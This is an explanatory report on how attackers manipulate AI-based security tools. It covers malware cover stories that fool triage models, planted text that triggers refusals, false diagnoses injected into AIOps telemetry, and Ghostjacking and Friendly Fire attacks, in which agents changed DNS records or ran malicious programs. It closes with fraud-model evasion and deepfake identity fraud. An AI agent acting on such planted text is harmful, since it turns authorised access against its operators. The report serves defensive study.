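| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 0 | 25 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 15 | 20 |

The cover story did not cause all the verdicts in the middle column. Choi and colleagues chose the 35 programs by Gemini's original ratings, and their comparison of confidence scores shows that before the change, GPT-5.5 Pro had already rated nine of its 25 programs "suspicious" and Claude had rated one of its 15 the same way. The story therefore caused at most 16 downgrades by GPT-5.5 Pro and 14 by Claude.

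When these two models still labeled a program malicious, their confidence scores fell slightly, by an average of 0.07 for GPT-5.5 Pro and 0.02 for Claude on a scale from 0 to 1. The change of label from malicious to suspicious probably matters more, because a team that reads files in order of priority may never reach one rated suspicious.

The cover story worked less well for 40 malicious Linux programs. Gemini rated 16 of them harmless, while GPT-5.5 Pro rated all but one malicious and Claude all but three. Choi and colleagues say the story fit these programs less well. Security software normally does much of what the Windows malware did, but the Linux samples looked more like programs for hijacking household devices, which are harder to pass off as legitimate.

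The researchers also tested a defence, a prompt telling Gemini that the attacker controls the text inside a file and that it must verify any claim in a file about itself. In a fresh run on the 35 Windows programs, Gemini rated 29 harmless without the prompt and still rated 15 (42.9%) harmless with it. The prompt never made a verdict worse.

Under the earlier break-even formula, a model with a 43% suppression rate still helps a team that would otherwise examine fewer than 57% of its files. At the original rate of 86%, it helps only a team that would otherwise examine fewer than 14%. Both figures assume that every attacker uses the cover story and that analysts can examine everything the model leaves open. They also exclude the model's ordinary mistakes, such as Gemini's failure to rate 15 of the 50 Windows programs malicious even before the researchers altered them.

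The change also weakened conventional detection. Windows Defender, Microsoft's built-in antivirus, detected 39 of the 50 original Windows programs but missed 10 of those 39 after the change. Defender does not interpret the story, so Choi and colleagues think the added data altered the file features Defender matches. Some of the danger would therefore exist without a language model, but the effect on Gemini was far larger.

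### Obeying an instruction and believing a story

Skynet's author wanted the model to follow instructions, whereas Choi and colleagues wanted it to accept false information. These two failures call for different defences.

A triage model should never follow a command inside a log or file, whatever the command says, because the contents are only evidence to analyze. Developers can train a model to follow this rule. Direct commands never changed a label in either experiment, which suggests that such training often works.

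A cover story works without any instructions to the model. The model does its assigned job, weighs the evidence and reaches the wrong conclusion. It can't ignore all identifying or explanatory text in files and logs, because legitimate programs also carry company names and descriptions of what they do, and real administrators run tests that look like attacks. Ignoring all of this information would cause many false alarms.

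*Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026), a malware study by the security company Cisco Talos, recommends building AI tools to treat text in a sample as evidence, never as instructions. This is sound advice against commands, but it does not stop a cover story, which works because the model accepts it as evidence.

The model needs information that the attacker does not control. Software companies often sign their programs with a digital signature, which ordinary code can check. Choi and colleagues propose having such code label each claim as verified, unverified or contradicted, so that the model doesn't have to judge whether it sounds plausible. They did not test this design. For the online shop, a fixed rule could likewise look up a supposed security test in the company's own schedule, and nothing in the attacker's request could change the result.

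Commands and stories can overlap. The false notes in Pandey and Bhujang's experiment claimed authority and also asked for a particular verdict, so they may have worked partly because the AI followed the request and partly because it accepted the notes as true. Choi and colleagues' results separate the two effects more clearly, and also show that an explanation persuades more than an assertion does. In an earlier test on the same 35 programs, Gemini rated 14 harmless when given a general claim of harmless intent, and 29 when given a story that explained their behaviour.

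Replacing the model with a person would remove the first problem more reliably than the second. An analyst wouldn't obey a comment ordering an AI to report no malware, and would probably become more suspicious of the file, but might believe a good cover story. Choi and colleagues did not give their altered programs to human analysts, so their results can't show how much more easily the programs fooled the models than they would have fooled people.

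### Making the model refuse

Malware authors have also found a way to exploit AI scanners without getting them to judge a file safe. *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, June 2026) describes a package infected by Shai-Hulud, a worm that spreads through npm, the main public library of JavaScript code. The malicious file began with text resembling a request for dangerous weapons information. The text was meant to trigger the guardrail that makes an AI model decline such requests, so that the scanner would stop before reporting the malicious code underneath.

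Cohen, a researcher at the security company JFrog, gave the file to several models. Claude's guardrail blocked the analysis however he submitted the file. Gemini blocked it when he used the programming interface, but the Gemini chatbot identified the malware. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a locally run version of Qwen reported both the planted text and the malicious code. In some blocked cases, the model had already started to describe the malware when the guardrail replaced its answer with a refusal.

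A model's skill at finding malware may therefore not protect a scanner that mishandles a missing answer. If the scanner treats a refusal as "nothing found", it fails open, and an attacker can get malware through by triggering a refusal. Cohen recommends sending refused files to a person, to conventional analysis or to a sandbox, an isolated computer where the program can run under observation. This keeps refused files from passing unchecked, although an attacker could then use refusals to create extra work.

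Fixed rules would have caught this package without any model. Among other warning signs, it ran a script automatically on installation, although it supposedly contained only type definitions, which don't need to run anything. The planted text did not change those signs, so a scanner that let either the rules or the model raise an alert would have caught the package.

Other malware tries to make the analysis fail. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes Mac malware containing 38 fake system messages that report problems such as full disks and exhausted memory. SentinelLABS believes the aim is to convince an AI agent that its session is failing, so that it stops the analysis. ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026) mentions an npm package that repeated a stock phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently to fill the model's context window before the model reached the malicious script.

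### Use by real attackers

Several of these techniques have appeared in real operations. SentinelLABS attributes Gaslight with high confidence to a cluster of North Korea-aligned activity. ESET found a refusal-triggering comment in a script that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, used against a target in Ukraine. Tom's Hardware reports in *New malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts* that Hades, a campaign aimed mostly at scientific and machine learning software packages, used similar comments.

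Attackers also copy one another. Fetterman examined 84 samples, from four malware families, that contained text meant to influence AI analysis. One of them, FRUITSHELL, gives an attacker remote control of a computer, but a comment at the top says the script only generates prime numbers and AI tools need not analyse it. Over the next 15 months, the identical comment appeared in nine other scripts from at least four separate attackers. Such copying can quickly raise the share of attackers who try to manipulate a triage model.

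There is much less evidence that these attempts succeed. In Fetterman's tests, the best techniques steered the result in the attacker's favour about 35% of the time. Cohen's results also come from his own tests, and SentinelLABS reports no test of whether Gaslight's messages work. Koi's *Two years, 17k downloads* describes an npm package, downloaded nearly 17,000 times, that contained a claim that its code was legitimate and tested. Koi does not know whether the claim ever fooled a security tool.

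A simpler explanation for the downloads is that npm did not remove the package after a security project identified an earlier version as malicious in February 2024, and vulnerability databases did not list the newer versions. People could have kept installing it even if nobody had used AI to scan packages.

In that case, the attempt to manipulate AI tools helped the defenders. Koi's scanner looks for such text, and it flagged the latest version because of the reassuring sentence. Fetterman argues that text meant to manipulate a model is always detectable, because it has to be in plain language for the model to read it.

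That argument holds best for copied text. A simple search would find all ten scripts with the FRUITSHELL comment. But as McHugh points out, attackers can express the same aim in many ways, so a search for known phrases will miss new ones. A cover story is even harder to search for, because a description of a security product looks much the same in malware as in the real product.

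## Security agents that can run commands and change systems

An agent with credentials can act on its own misreading of a log, which gives an attacker better odds than a triage model does. An attacker hiding an intrusion that leaves ten log entries may need a triage model to misread all ten, but only one of ten attempts has to succeed to make an agent carry out a harmful change. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one of the ten works is about 65%.

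### False error messages and damaging repairs

AIOps (AI for IT operations) means using AI to keep computer systems running. When an alert goes off, an AIOps agent reads the system's telemetry, which consists of logs, performance measurements, and traces of each request's path through the system. It then works out a cause and either recommends a repair to an engineer or carries it out.

*When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an outsider could choose the repair that a company's AI agent makes. The attacker doesn't know which agent or model the company uses and can only send requests to the company's public website.

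The attack relies on error messages. When a request fails, websites usually log part of what the user sent so that engineers can diagnose the failure. The researchers' tool, AIOpsDoom, maps the site's public pages and then sends faulty requests with the attacker's text in every field it can safely change. On a test social network, 120 requests produced 29 telemetry records containing the text. A burst of errors can also set off the alert that starts the agent, so the attacker can influence when the agent runs as well as what it reads.

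The planted text gives a false explanation for the errors and a matching repair. In one example, the text appeared in the log in place of a username. It attributed the errors to an outdated web server and recommended an upgrade from a software source that the attacker would control. The agent accepted the explanation and proposed the upgrade. It also looked up the server's exact version and added it to the diagnosis. Pasquini and colleagues warn that such details, which the attacker never supplied, make a false diagnosis more convincing to reviewers.

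The main evaluation covered three applications, two agent designs and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The attacker tried to get the agent to choose one of three repairs: adding a malicious software source, downgrading a program to a version with known flaws, or weakening a security setting. Across 180 runs, the agent chose the attacker's repair 90% of the time on average.

The attack succeeded 97% of the time on the social network, 92% on an online shop and 82% on a hotel booking site. The hotel site recorded only the web addresses in the attacker's requests, and their encoding garbled the text. GPT-4.1 chose the attacker's repair in 84% of runs, compared with 96% for GPT-4o.

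A run counted as a successful attack if the agent proposed the attacker's repair, so the 90% figure measures bad decisions, not compromised servers. Both models are now old. *LogJack*, *Ghostjacking* and *Friendly Fire*, discussed below, provide evidence on newer ones.

As in the triage experiments, a plausible story worked where commands failed. Pasquini and colleagues tried ten standard prompt injections on the set-up that had been easiest to attack. None succeeded, and the agent identified more than half of the attempts as malicious. A false repair, like the cover stories in malware, need not contain anything addressed to an AI. Among detectors built to find prompt injection, Microsoft's PromptShields and Meta's Prompt-Guard 2 caught none of the false repairs, and a research system called DataSentinel caught 15%.

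### Removing the attacker's text

Pasquini and colleagues also built a defence, AIOpsShield, which removes outsiders' text from telemetry before the agent reads it. Before deployment, the defender sends the site the same kinds of faulty requests, but with a harmless marker in place of the attack. If a telemetry record then contains the marker, an outsider can write to it. A language model helps write a template for each such record, showing which parts came from outside.

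Once the agent is running, software uses the templates to replace those parts with neutral labels such as "User#12". The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still see that one username caused fifty errors. Engineers can still read the original records.

The set-up produced 84 templates for the social network, 12 for the hotel site and 132 for the shop. When the researchers repeated their attacks, none succeeded. They also gave an agent 12 ordinary problems, three times each, to see whether the missing text made it less useful. It succeeded in 17 of 36 runs with the shield and 18 without.

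AIOpsShield depends on three assumptions:

- The defender can find every telemetry record that an outsider can influence.
- Those records are regular enough for software to separate the outsider's text from the rest.
- The agent can do its job without that text.

Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge that the set-up might miss an entry point and that some records may have no regular structure. The defender has an advantage in finding entry points because they can read the application's source code. The repeated attacks were not designed to look for gaps in the shield, so they don't show how well it would withstand an attacker who looked for them. The shield also can't stop text that arrives by another route, such as a compromised tool.

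The third assumption is the hardest to satisfy in a SOC. Pasquini and colleagues expect their attack to work on SOC agents, which read similar data, but the defence may work less well there. An analyst investigating a SQL injection needs to see what the visitor typed, because that text is the attack, while an engineer fixing a misconfigured port does not. The 12 test problems involved misconfigured ports and missing database users, so they provide little evidence of how well the defence would work in security investigations.

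### A blocked request that changed a company's web address

In August 2026, the security company Tenet presented an attack called Ghostjacking at the DEF CON hacking conference. SC Media's *'GhostJacking' attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* describes how it worked against an agent connected to Cloudflare:

1. The attacker sends a request that Cloudflare's firewall will block, with a false finding from a "security scanner" in the user agent field.
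2. The firewall blocks the request and logs it, including the false finding.
3. An analyst asks an AI agent to review the log and fix any problems.
4. The agent "fixes" the false finding by changing the company's DNS records, which tell browsers and mail servers where to find the company.

The company's web traffic and email can then go to the attacker, while the agent reports that it has solved the problem. The attacker doesn't need a Cloudflare password, because the agent already has permission to read the logs and change DNS records. The change therefore looks like authorised work.

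Tenet reported that the attack worked in nine out of ten trials with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6. Coker (2026), in *"Ghostjacking" Exploits AI Agents' Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls*, adds that the agent used Cloudflare's recommended set-up. With only ten trials, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to almost 100%, assuming the trials were independent.

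This result seems to conflict with *LogJack*, which tested eight models on cloud logs containing planted commands. When given permission to fix problems, Llama 3.3 70B ran the planted command in 86% of trials, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran it in none of 160 trials.

Part of the difference may come from how *LogJack* counts success. The 0% covers only exact copies of the planted command, and Sonnet 4.6 ran some other dangerous command in 19% of trials. The wording of the attacks may matter more, because a model that resists every text in a fixed test can still fail on a new one. *LogJack* used a fixed set of texts that its author wrote by hand. According to SecurityWeek's *'Ghostjacking' Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*, Tenet had one AI session develop an attack on another, using each refusal to find wording the target would accept. SecurityWeek does not say whether Tenet used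 this method for the Cloudflare trials.

Tenet also attacked agents connected to Datadog, which monitors computer systems, and Sentry, which collects software errors. Companies often leave a Datadog key in their website's public code, and anyone who copies the key can submit a fake urgent alert. When an engineer asked an agent to check for errors, the agent ran the attacker's command and exposed cloud credentials.

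In the Sentry attack, Sentry's own agent, Seer, read a fake error report and presented the attacker's fix as its own conclusion. A coding agent then relied on Seer's analysis and ran the attacker's code.

### Estimates of exposure and the vendors' replies

All of these attacks took place in controlled tests, and PointGuard AI's *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands* found no confirmed use against a real company. The figures for how many companies are at risk measure very different things.

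| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 48 organisations, including six in the Fortune 500 | Organisations that Tenet found using a potentially vulnerable Cloudflare set-up |
| More than 2,700 | Datadog keys that Tenet found exposed online |
| Nearly 2,400 | Sentry keys that Tenet found exposed online |
| More than 15,000 organisations | An extrapolation by Tenet |
| Half of the Fortune 500 | A headline estimate of vulnerable companies |

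The Russian news site SecurityLab explains that Tenet reached its figure of 15,000 by extrapolating from 73 public items about 48 companies (*Межсетевой экран заблокировал атаку — а потом сам её и провёл*, 2026). "Half of the Fortune 500" appears to be based on Cloudflare's and Datadog's customer numbers, since Coker reports that 42% of these companies use Cloudflare and 48% use Datadog. But a customer is exposed only if it also has an agent that reads the attacker's text and can act on it. Tenet confirmed a potentially vulnerable Cloudflare set-up at six Fortune 500 companies, or 1.2%. The true figure could be much higher, since Tenet could only find set-ups that left a public trace.

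Tenet says it reported the problems to all three vendors in June. Sentry's response is the best documented, though Tenet is the only source for it. Sentry was responding to Agentjacking, an earlier version of the attack that also used fake error reports. Forkast reports that Sentry acknowledged the problem the same day but declined to fix the root cause, calling it "technically not defensible". Sentry did add a filter for the particular text Tenet had used. Pinggy explains that Sentry can't reliably tell a malicious report from a real one because real error messages also contain code.

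SC Media, SecurityWeek and Coker don't quote any reply from Cloudflare or Datadog. Tenet says that the vendors fixed what they could before the talk, and that the platforms accept they can't fix the remaining problem themselves. Anthropic fixed a separate flaw that Tenet found in the sandbox of its Claude Desktop app.

Vendors can't just delete the attacker's text from their logs, because it is evidence. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) argues that the problem is worse for decoys, the fake files or servers that defenders use as bait, because an intruder who can write to one can expect a defender to read what they wrote.

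### A security review that ran the malicious program

In July 2026, Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute published Friendly Fire, an attack on agents that check other people's code for security problems. They tested it on Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and on OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, with GPT-5.5.

Both agents ran in a mode where a classifier approves commands that seem safe and refers only risky ones to a person. Users have to turn these modes on. The researchers added no plugins or special settings.

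Researchers took a copy of geopy, a widely used library for looking up map coordinates, and added a malicious program that the library never uses. They also added a script that launched the program, documentation recommending the script as a routine security check, and a harmless source file that made the program look legitimate. They then asked each agent to test the library's security. The agents read the documentation, inspected the files, judged them safe and ran the malicious program without asking the user.

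Milanov and Khlaaf designed the attack for Sonnet 4.6, and it worked on the other three models without changes. They say they repeated it "numerous times, with success" but give no success rate, so readers can't rank the models by how often the attack worked.

Newer models sometimes noticed part of the deception. In some runs, Sonnet 5 recognised that the added files did not belong to the original library, and Opus 4.8 saw that the program did not match its supposed source code, but both still ran the program. *LogJack* reports a similar failure in Gemini 2.5 Pro, which removed a suspicious web address from a planted command and then ran the rest. Spotting something odd therefore protects a system only if the agent then stops.

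Milanov and Khlaaf ended the experiment once the program ran, without trying to gain higher privileges, spread to other computers or escape from a sandbox. According to The Hacker News (2026), the program ran directly on the host computer in their test, with no sandbox. Milanov and Khlaaf argue that a sandbox might not be enough, citing recent flaws in Claude Code's own sandbox, but they did not combine those flaws with their attack. Daniel Vaughan's *The Friendly Fire Exploit* (2026) argues that Codex's default settings would have blocked the attack.

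Milanov and Khlaaf told Anthropic and OpenAI about the attack, although it falls outside both companies' disclosure policies. ITPro's article *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity could be turned against you* reports that neither company answered its request for comment. The Hacker News reported in July that there was no patch to wait for, because AI Now considers the weakness part of the agents' design.

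AI Now concludes that governments should reconsider using such agents for cyber defence. Eljan Mahammadli of the company Polygraf AI disagrees in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*. He accepts that a model update won't solve the problem, but he blames designs in which one process reads untrusted data, runs commands and has access to sensitive systems. If he is right, defenders can keep using AI as long as they separate these capabilities.

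### Reading untrusted text and acting on it

All three attacks succeeded because the agent that read the attacker's text also had authority that the attacker wanted.

| | AIOps | Ghostjacking (Cloudflare) | Friendly Fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker wrote | A false diagnosis, in failed web requests | A false scanner finding, in a blocked request | Misleading documentation and a malicious program |
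| The agent's task | Find and repair a fault | Review the firewall's log | Check a library for security problems |
| The authority it used | Choosing a repair | Changing DNS records | Running programs on the user's computer |

Each agent did something that looked like a reasonable way to finish its task, which helps explain why filters for suspicious commands were of little use.

This combination is broader than the "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and external communication that the security researcher Ken Huang described at a 2026 conference (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Those three together let an attacker steal information, but an attacker who wants to redirect a website or install vulnerable software doesn't need the agent to have access to private data.

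Large companies already have agents that read untrusted text and can run commands. Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) describes a study of files that websites publish for AI models to read. On 120 sites, these files pointed to software packages or web domains that nobody had registered. The researchers registered a handful of the names and published packages that notified them when a computer ran the code. The first notification from a Fortune 500 company's computer arrived within an hour, and a few dozen more notifications followed. Coding agents, including Claude and Codex, were involved in these installations. The packages did no harm, but an attacker could have registered the same names.

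Real attackers have also tried to manipulate agents with authority. Datadog describes an account that targeted nine software repositories in February and March 2026. According to sysdesign-wiki's *When an AI agent came knocking* (2026), two of the account's messages contained commands for a Claude-based agent that sorted incoming reports. The commands told the agent to relabel every report and change who was responsible for the code. Claude identified the attempt as malicious and carried on sorting. However, these were undisguised commands, which models generally resist better than instructions presented as a plausible repair.

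The most direct remedy is to remove the agent's permission to make changes. IANS's *'Ghostjacking' Shows How Attackers Can Turn Trusted Data Into AI Commands* (2026) recommends read-only access for agents that read logs and alerts. In the Cloudflare attack, a read-only agent might still have treated the false finding as true, but it could not have changed the DNS records.

Prompt instructions are a weaker substitute. When *LogJack* told its agents to investigate without making any fixes, seven of the eight models ran the planted command in fewer than 2% of trials, but Llama still ran it in 30%. Instructions to ignore untrusted data seem to work less well. In Tenet's Agentjacking tests, agents were given detailed instructions to do this and still ran the attacker's code. This may be because an agent can obey "make no changes" without working out which text to trust.

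Blocking an agent's outgoing connections by default, as Tenet recommends, also helps in some cases. It would stop the agent from downloading malicious code or sending out stolen data. It would probably not have stopped the Cloudflare attack, because the agent changed the DNS records through a connection it needed for its work. It also would not have kept the Friendly Fire program from running, because the program was already on the computer.

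Another option is to have one agent read the untrusted text and a different agent act. This can fail, as it did in the Sentry attack. The coding agent never had to read the original report, but Seer passed on the attacker's fix in its own words, which made it seem more trustworthy. The separation works better if the reading agent can pass on only a narrow result, such as one network address to block. An attacker might still get the wrong address blocked, but could not pass a command to the acting agent.

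Human approval can also keep an agent from acting directly on what it reads. Tenet's Agentjacking attack worked 85% of the time in controlled tests with more than 100 consenting organisations. Pinggy reports that most of the failed attacks were against agents that asked for confirmation before running an unfamiliar package. Approval is less reliable when the person sees only the agent's account of the problem, as an engineer might when approving an AIOps repair.

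### Would these attacks have existed without the agent?

The Cloudflare attack is the clearest case of an AI stage making a new attack possible. The firewall had already blocked the request, and without the agent, the attacker's text would have sat harmlessly in the log. An analyst reading the entry could see that the supposed scanner finding came from the blocked visitor and would be unlikely to redirect the company's website because of it.

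The Datadog and Sentry attacks are less clear examples of AI enlarging the attack surface. The exposed keys already let outsiders send fake alerts to engineers, and a hurried engineer might run a command suggested in one. The agent probably makes the attack more likely to succeed, but Tenet did not run the same test on people.

If a fixed rule, rather than an AIOps agent, restarted the server whenever errors passed a threshold, an attacker could still force a restart by causing enough errors, but could not choose a different repair. An engineer reading the raw log would see advice about software upgrades where a username should be, and might well become suspicious. The agent therefore seems to have made most of this attack possible, although Pasquini and colleagues did not test how engineers would respond.

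Whether the agent in Friendly Fire enlarged the attack surface depends on what it replaced. A scanner that only reads code would never have run the malicious program. A human reviewer might have, since the documentation recommended the script as a security check. An attacker who can alter a library could also attack without any AI involved, by putting malicious code in the part that everyone uses. A company that inspected such a library and rejected it would have been safe, but an agent that can run programs can cause the harm during the inspection.

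An agent that makes a new attack possible may still be worth having if attackers rarely try it or can do little with it. In the earlier worked example, an agent saved $2m a year and each successful manipulation cost $5m. At a 90% success rate, the agent breaks even at about one attempt every 27 months. If it could only block single addresses for an hour, and each successful manipulation cost $50,000, it would break even at about 44 attempts a year, provided it still saved $2m. No one yet knows the success rate at real companies. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that existing evidence, including the AIOpsDoom tests, provides no estimate of how safe these agents are in production.

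## Fraud scoring and identity checks

Banks and payment companies used machine learning to detect fraud long before anyone gave a language model access to servers. Like Cloudflare's bot score, most fraud models work from a list of traits, so they are immune to prompt injection. But every payment gets an answer within moments, and a fraudster whose payment is declined can change something and try again.

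### How a payment gets its score

Suppose someone pays an online shop €300 by card. Software first collects features for the fraud model. Raw features describe the payment, such as its amount, time and the device used. Aggregated features compare it with the card's earlier activity, such as the number of payments in the past hour and the owner's usual spending. The model turns these features into a risk score, and fixed rules turn the score into an action. The bank might approve the payment, refuse it, refer it to an analyst or ask the payer to prove who they are, for example with a code sent to their phone.

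The threshold often depends on how many customers the company is willing to disturb. *TRIDENT-Seq* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system at Ant International, which processes payments for digital wallets, shopping platforms and merchants. The system intervenes in the riskiest 0.5% of payments and has 250 milliseconds to handle each one.

At that speed, analysts can look at only a few payments. *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) points out that a fraudulent payment therefore only has to pass the automatic checks and doesn't need to look plausible to a person.

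### What each answer tells a fraudster

If a payment is approved, the fraudster learns that the stolen card works and that this combination of shop, amount and device gets through. A challenge suggests that the card is still active but that something about the payment looked wrong. After a refusal, the fraudster knows to change something, but may also lose the use of the card.

In one respect, a learned model can be harder to probe than the fixed rule it replaces. If a bank secretly refused payments above some whole number of euros between 1 and 1,024, a fraudster could find the number in ten attempts, because each attempt can halve the remaining range. A model that weighs dozens of features has no single limit to find, and its answer for one card may not hold for the next, which has a different history.

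Fraudsters probe the machine-learning stages of a pipeline. Han and colleagues traced one who tried a new card on the same device after a first refusal, then changed both card and device after a second. The third attempt succeeded, 120 seconds after the first.

A small test payment, such as €1, shows an attacker whether the bank has blocked the card, risks little, and adds a normal-looking entry to the card's history.

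In "account warming", a fraudster builds up a longer history of routine activity before misusing the account. Suppose a bank flags any payment more than five times an account's average. If the account has made 20 payments averaging €40, the limit is €200. After ten more payments of €190, none of which is flagged, the average is €90 and the limit is €450. This resembles the attack on the retraining intrusion detector described earlier, but here only the customer's profile changes and the model stays the same. Ventura notes that frauds the bank mistakes for legitimate payments can also enter its retraining data.

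A fraudster who takes over someone's account can use its history. *Security evaluation of a banking fraud analysis system* (Carminati, Polino and colleagues, 2018) describes a tool that hides fraud within a customer's normal spending, and shows that the attack was feasible on data from one of Italy's largest banks. Fraudsters can also split a large payment into smaller ones that each stay below the model's threshold.

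Banks can make their answers less informative, for instance by giving the same message for every refusal. *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (2026) proposes making a model's responses less predictable, so an attacker needs more attempts. However, vague answers also keep honest customers from learning why their payment failed.

### Experiments on evading fraud models

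*Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (Carminati, Santini and colleagues, 2020) tested six detectors on real bank transfers with simulated frauds added. In the main scenario, the attacker knew nothing about the detector but had an old set of transactions from the same banking group and one month of each victim's history, which malware could have stolen. The attacker trained a substitute model on the old data and used it to choose amounts and times that looked safe. The bank could inspect only the most suspicious 1% of transactions.

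The table shows the results when the attacker tried to steal €50,000 from each victim in 20 payments of €2,500. The "ordinary" frauds are simulated frauds that were not specially designed to evade the detector.

| Detector | Ordinary frauds missed | Evasive payments missed | Victims with at least one payment flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest (many decision trees that vote) | 4% | 63% | 93% |
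| Neural network | 13% | 85% | 44% |
| XGBoost (decision trees that correct one another) | 6% | 80% | 69% |
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum of features) | 54% | 100% | 0% |
| Active learning (a model that learns from analysts' reviews) | 10% | 54% | 100% |
| Banksealer (a system in use at a bank) | 89% | 95% | 6% |

Banksealer's 95% miss rate is weak evidence that evasion works, because with the bank's own settings it also missed 89% of ordinary frauds. The attack made a large difference against the random forest. That detector missed 63% of the evasive payments, but it flagged at least one payment for 93% of victims. If the bank freezes an account after the first flag, the rest of the theft fails.

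Knowing more about the detector helped the attacker surprisingly little unless they had a perfect copy of it. With a perfect copy, they could test each payment in advance and were never caught.

Lunghi and colleagues tested an attacker with no transaction data. Their program chose the details of each payment, received only the bank's approval or refusal, and used that to adjust its next choice. The simulated bank used either a random forest or a neural network, along with a fixed rule that refused extreme values. On ordinary data, the random forest caught 82% of frauds and the neural network caught 81%.

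| Model and attacker | Success over first 300 attempts | Success over 4,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest, attacker controls every feature | 15% | 75% |
| Random forest, attacker can't see or control card and terminal histories | 24% | 28% |
| Neural network, attacker controls every feature | 72% | 89% |
| Neural network, attacker can't see or control card and terminal histories | 80% | 97% |

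In the realistic cases, where the attacker doesn't control the histories, thousands of attempts barely helped against the random forest, while the neural network let nearly everything through. A bank that chose between the two by their accuracy on past fraud would have had no reason to prefer the safer random forest.

If the bank blocks a card after each refusal, a fraudster who succeeds in 15% of 300 attempts loses about 255 cards. These results come from generated data in which half the payments were frauds, so the rates at a real bank could be very different. The random forest did worse on real card data. The attack succeeded 64% to 69% of the time over 4,000 attempts, even when the attacker couldn't control three-quarters of the features. But that data was anonymised, so the researchers had to choose those features at random.

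In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested more directly how much an attack's success depends on who controls the features. They attacked neural networks with full knowledge of their workings and counted the altered records that were valid and received a different verdict. With online payments, the count averaged 94 when the attacker could alter any field, but only 4 when limited to fields a customer controls. With loan applications, the same restriction raised the count from 2,071 to 2,832. Borrowers report their own income and reasons for borrowing, and the loan model relied on such fields. The counts overstate successful fraud because they include honest records that the attack made look suspicious.

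Some experiments give the attacker powers that no fraudster has. *Foe for Fraud* (Fok, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reduced the share of frauds that a logistic regression caught from 92% to 56% by shifting all 30 features, 28 of which were anonymised combinations of the original data. A fraudster can't set those combinations directly, and there may be no real payment with the altered values.

### What learned scoring catches

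The best evidence for learned scoring comes from live payments. From June to October 2026, Han and colleagues randomly assigned 28 million of Ant International's transactions to three models, each of which could intervene in the same share of payments. Chargebacks (payments reversed after a dispute) made up a 37.7% smaller share of the money paid with the new model than with the company's previous model.

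The researchers first let the models score payments to small merchants for eight weeks without stopping any, to see which turned out to be fraudulent. The 0.5% of payments that the new model ranked riskiest included 29.8% of the fraud, compared with 7.4% for the old model. If a million payments included 1,000 frauds, interrupting the riskiest 0.5% would catch about 298 frauds with the new model and 74 with the old one, but either model would also interrupt more than 4,700 honest payers.

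Probing also gives the defender information, because the new model reads up to 300 of a customer's past payments and can detect patterns across payments that look harmless individually. In one group of histories that the model had placed close together, most showed signs of evasion. When customers in this group tried again, 95.6% of attempts went to the same merchant, typically within five minutes, compared with almost 23 hours elsewhere.

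The old model was also learned, so the test doesn't show how much either model would improve on fixed rules. It also provides little evidence of how well fraudsters could adapt. Each model handled only about a tenth of the company's transactions, so a fraudster's next attempt would usually go to a different system. 77% of payments to small merchants had no history for the model to use. The remaining 23% accounted for most of the fraud, but that could change if fraudsters moved to new accounts.

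Fixed rules would also be vulnerable to most of these attacks. The model mainly changes how many attempts an attacker needs and how much fraud gets through in the meantime.

### Faces and voices in place of a clerk

Remote identity checks changed the attack surface more. New customers used to show a passport to a clerk. When the Dutch bank ABN AMRO introduced sign-up by smartphone, it instead asked for a photo of the document, a selfie and a one-cent transfer, according to Biometric Update's *ABN Amro banking customers can confirm ID with a selfie*. In such systems, a face model compares the selfie with the document. Many also include a liveness check, which looks for signs that a real person is in front of the camera, sometimes by asking the applicant to blink or turn their head.

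FF News distinguishes two ways to cheat. In a presentation attack, the fraudster shows the camera something false, such as a mask or a screen playing a deepfake (a realistic AI-generated imitation). In an injection attack, the fraudster bypasses the camera and feeds false video into the software. A liveness check may detect a screen's glare or a mask's edge, but injected video contains neither. The defender also needs to know whether the video came from a real camera, which is difficult when the applicant owns the phone.

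A tax fraud case in Shanghai shows how injection works. According to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*, two people bought high-definition photos and personal information on a black market. They used an app to make the faces nod, blink and open their mouths, then used a modified phone to send the video to a government identity system in place of the camera's picture. The system accepted the video, and their shell company issued false tax invoices. The pair had operated since 2018. Prosecutors valued the invoices at 500 million yuan ($76.2 million), a figure ID Tech Wire also gives, though the state may have lost a different amount.

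A man used altered images of his own face to open 46 accounts at ABN AMRO in other people's names. DutchNews.nl's *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs* (2026) reports that some of the identity documents came from social media and others from people who had answered an advertisement for a flat. Brside, a security company, says the images blended his features with each victim's photo. The fraud came to light when one application paired a woman's document with a man's face. The man said he knew nothing about the deepfakes, but the court convicted him in June 2026 and sentenced him to 30 months in prison, six of them suspended.

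He would have needed physical documents and 46 personal appearances to do this at a branch, so the remote process made the fraud much easier. The face model is only part of the reason, because a clerk who received the same images by email might also have accepted a good blend. With the remote process, the bank could no longer handle the document or see the person holding it.

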